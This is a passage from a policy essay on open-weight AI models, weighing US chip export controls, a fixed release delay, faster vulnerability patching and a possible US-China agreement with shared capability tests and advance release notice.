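Chip controls act before a model exists. Amodei asks for them mainly because he fears that an authoritarian government could use superior AI to win permanent military dominance or repress its own people. That fear largely applies whether or not the government publishes its models. He expects chip controls to reduce misuse only indirectly, by slowing the training of models outside American jurisdiction. He also wants to restrict distillation, because copying a stronger model's answers takes much less computing power than training from scratch and lets Chinese companies get around part of the chip shortage.

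The American rule of 16 November on rented computing, for example, requires a supplier to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre that will give Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The limit applies to the combined total across linked data centres. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some American companies.

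If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its maximum, 750 chips could train a model on the scale of Kimi K2.5 in about 230 days. The model in the example would take them more than three years. A Chinese company could still do useful experiments below the limit, but to train a leading model it would need a licence, several separate sites, or chips in China.

None of this would stop the example model, which already exists. The rule might delay the company's next model, as it may already have delayed Z.ai's GLM-5.5. Action against distillation would also come too late, and would require proof that the company had copied a closed model. Sanctions would then punish the company and deter American hosts from offering its model, but the published weights would remain available. Before release, closed developers can protect themselves by finding and blocking accounts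 that harvest answers on an industrial scale, which requires no treaty and has little effect on ordinary customers.

The main objection to both measures is that they protect the leading companies. Anthropic competes with the developers that would lose chips, and it sells the answers that distillers copy. Amodei has denied ever aiming to protect American companies from competition. Whatever his motives, customers would have fewer cheap models to choose from, and Anthropic could more easily keep its prices up. Not every incumbent would benefit, since Nvidia would lose chip sales. UA.News' *US tightens controls on AI technology exports* notes that politicians of both parties had criticised Nvidia's Jensen Huang for wanting looser export rules. American open developers might gain, because their strongest competitors would slow down.

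The Lawfare article also disputes the premise that denying AI to rivals keeps the United States ahead. Moonshot's progress with far less computing power than OpenAI gives that argument some support. A shortage of chips also gives Chinese companies a reason to publish. Chip controls therefore probably lengthen China's lag without making its developers any less open. The controls are the strongest measure the United States can take mostly by itself, but the delay helps only if defenders use it.

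### A fixed delay behind the closed frontier

Developers could instead agree on the delay directly, and publish weights only after a closed model of equal ability had been out for a set time. This rule wouldn't close any model permanently or require anyone to prove that a model is safe, and developers could sell access to their models while they waited.

The rule is flawed because the length of the lag is a poor measure of the danger. In the example, a required delay of six months would let the company publish at once, however dangerous the model was, while a delay of twelve months would make it wait another four months, even if every important flaw had already been repaired.

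Also, no one can measure the lag precisely enough to enforce such a rule. Estimates for GLM-5.3 ran from about four months to seven, so a six-month rule would have made Z.ai wait about two months by the lowest estimate and not at all by the highest. Developers would also argue over when the waiting period starts. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, so a rule that counted from general availability would have let Anthropic hold back every open rival by never releasing the model widely.

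That is also why the rule would suit incumbents. It would guarantee that open models stayed behind by an amount that closed developers could influence. Lawful users without access to the best closed models would wait longest, and a company in Hugging Face's position in July would have had to investigate the attack with a weaker model. Commey's work on withholding models suggests that delay can hurt defenders more than skilled attackers if the attackers find a substitute first. Any developer that ignored the rule would also be the only one offering the newest open model. A delay is easier to justify for a particular model with a known danger, while people make specific repairs.

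### Spending the window on defence

Defenders can use the lag between closed and open models, however long it is, and can do most of what they need to without permission from Beijing or any developer of open models. Suppose that closed models reveal a set of software flaws, and that owners repair half of the remaining flaws each year. After eight months, when the example model comes out, 63% of the flaws are still there. Delaying the release by another four months would lower that to 50%. If owners instead repaired half of the remaining flaws every three months, only 16% would be left after eight months, even without the delay. These rates are invented, but they show why speeding up repairs can help more than postponing a release.

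Repairing shared software also requires less cooperation than restricting releases. Everyone can use the best patch anyone writes, so one rich government or company could pay to repair a widely used program. People will still spend too little on repairs, as Hirshleifer's theory predicts, but a reluctant country cannot undo a patch the way it can undo everyone else's restraint by allowing one release.

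Project Glasswing's members found thousands of vulnerabilities, but a flaw remains dangerous until someone writes a patch and the owner installs it. Small hospitals and water companies often have nobody to install patches, and some old machines will never get one. An attacker needs only one flaw that the owner has missed. Public money would probably do the most good if it were spent on getting patches installed.

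Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues for keeping a healthy mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools can spread widely, and for dropping export controls that do not achieve their aims. The case for keeping open models is consistent with the evidence from Hugging Face, whose investigators needed a model they could run themselves. But that need does not mean every new advance has to reach attackers and defenders on the same day.

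In the example, the company would publish its model and lawful users would lose nothing. The release would harm organisations that had not finished their repairs, but the harm would be limited if only a few were left. Officials who had tested the closed model eight months earlier could have told hospitals and power companies what to fix first.

Defence without an agreement can do much more against hacking than against a pandemic. Tse and colleagues count compulsory checks on synthetic DNA orders as part of resilience, because someone who wants to build a virus from its sequence usually has to buy the pieces. But a customer refused by one supplier can try another, so the checks are only as effective as those of the laxest supplier willing to ship to that customer. Stocks of vaccines and protective equipment don't have this weakness, but they take years to build up.

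### What an agreement would need

An agreement on open weights would help most where defence is slow. It could restrict only which weights companies publish, without limiting what they train or what armies use. Even so, the United States and China would need a threshold, tests that both trusted, and a way to check each other's compliance.

A threshold of 10²⁶ operations would miss the example model, which took less than a third of that computing power. The figure looks convenient because it appears in the Chinese draft and, as ChinaTalk points out, in a Biden executive order and a California law. A threshold based on what the model can do would catch it, and the two governments already describe much the same danger from hacking. China's commerce ministry says AI that writes malicious code could threaten "the shared security of humanity" in the hands of non-state groups, according to Global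 Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. The governments might agree that nobody should publish a model that can fully exploit more than a certain share of a secret set of recent flaws, though they would still argue about the share.

Countries can share tests of open models more easily than tests of closed ones. OpenAI would never give its weights to a Chinese laboratory, but a company about to publish its weights has little left to protect. Each country could test its own developers' models by an agreed method and send the other the results, along with a hash of the tested file, a short code that changes if even one weight changes. After publication, the other country could confirm that the public file was the one tested and repeat the tests. This would expose a false report within days, but too late to stop the release. Neither country would want the tests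 to reveal its best knowledge of the other's software flaws, either. Özcan and colleagues' idea of institutes that work with secret evidence and share only guidance might help with this secrecy problem.

Compliance then depends on whether a government cares about the next agreement. Take the earlier game between two states, with the harm H between 1 and 3. A state that cheats gains 3 − H once. After that neither side restricts anything, so it gets 1 − H with each new generation of models, where keeping the agreement would have given it 0. If it values each generation at a fraction δ of the one before, keeping the agreement pays when

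δ ≥ (3 − H) / 2

At H = 2, the state has to value the next generation at least half as much as this one, and at H = 2.5, at least a quarter as much. The formula assumes that the other side always knows who cheated. But a state that cheated could claim that thieves had leaked the weights, so an agreement should make each government responsible for leaks from its own companies.

Chinese officials should already learn about a model like the one in the example before its release, through China's export register. To offer China the same notice, the American government would have to require companies to give advance notice of their releases, which it has so far chosen not to do.

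After Trump and Xi met in September, Axios reported that they had agreed to hold a dialogue on "super intelligence", and the American side also announced a channel for AI incidents. The two governments could use either to discuss open weights, but by early December there was no public sign that they had. Meanwhile, each has acted alone, China with its draft controls in October and the United States with its chip rule in November. Trivium China's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments* had described this pattern in July, when Beijing was moving to restrict the spread of Chinese models abroad just as Washington was moving to restrict their spread in the United States.

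Advance notice would be a modest first use for the incident channel, since neither side would have to give up a release or accept the other's tests. If Beijing passed on the registration of the example model, American officials would have up to two weeks to warn the organisations most at risk. That is too short for most repairs but long enough to disconnect a vulnerable machine. China could expect the same notice in return.
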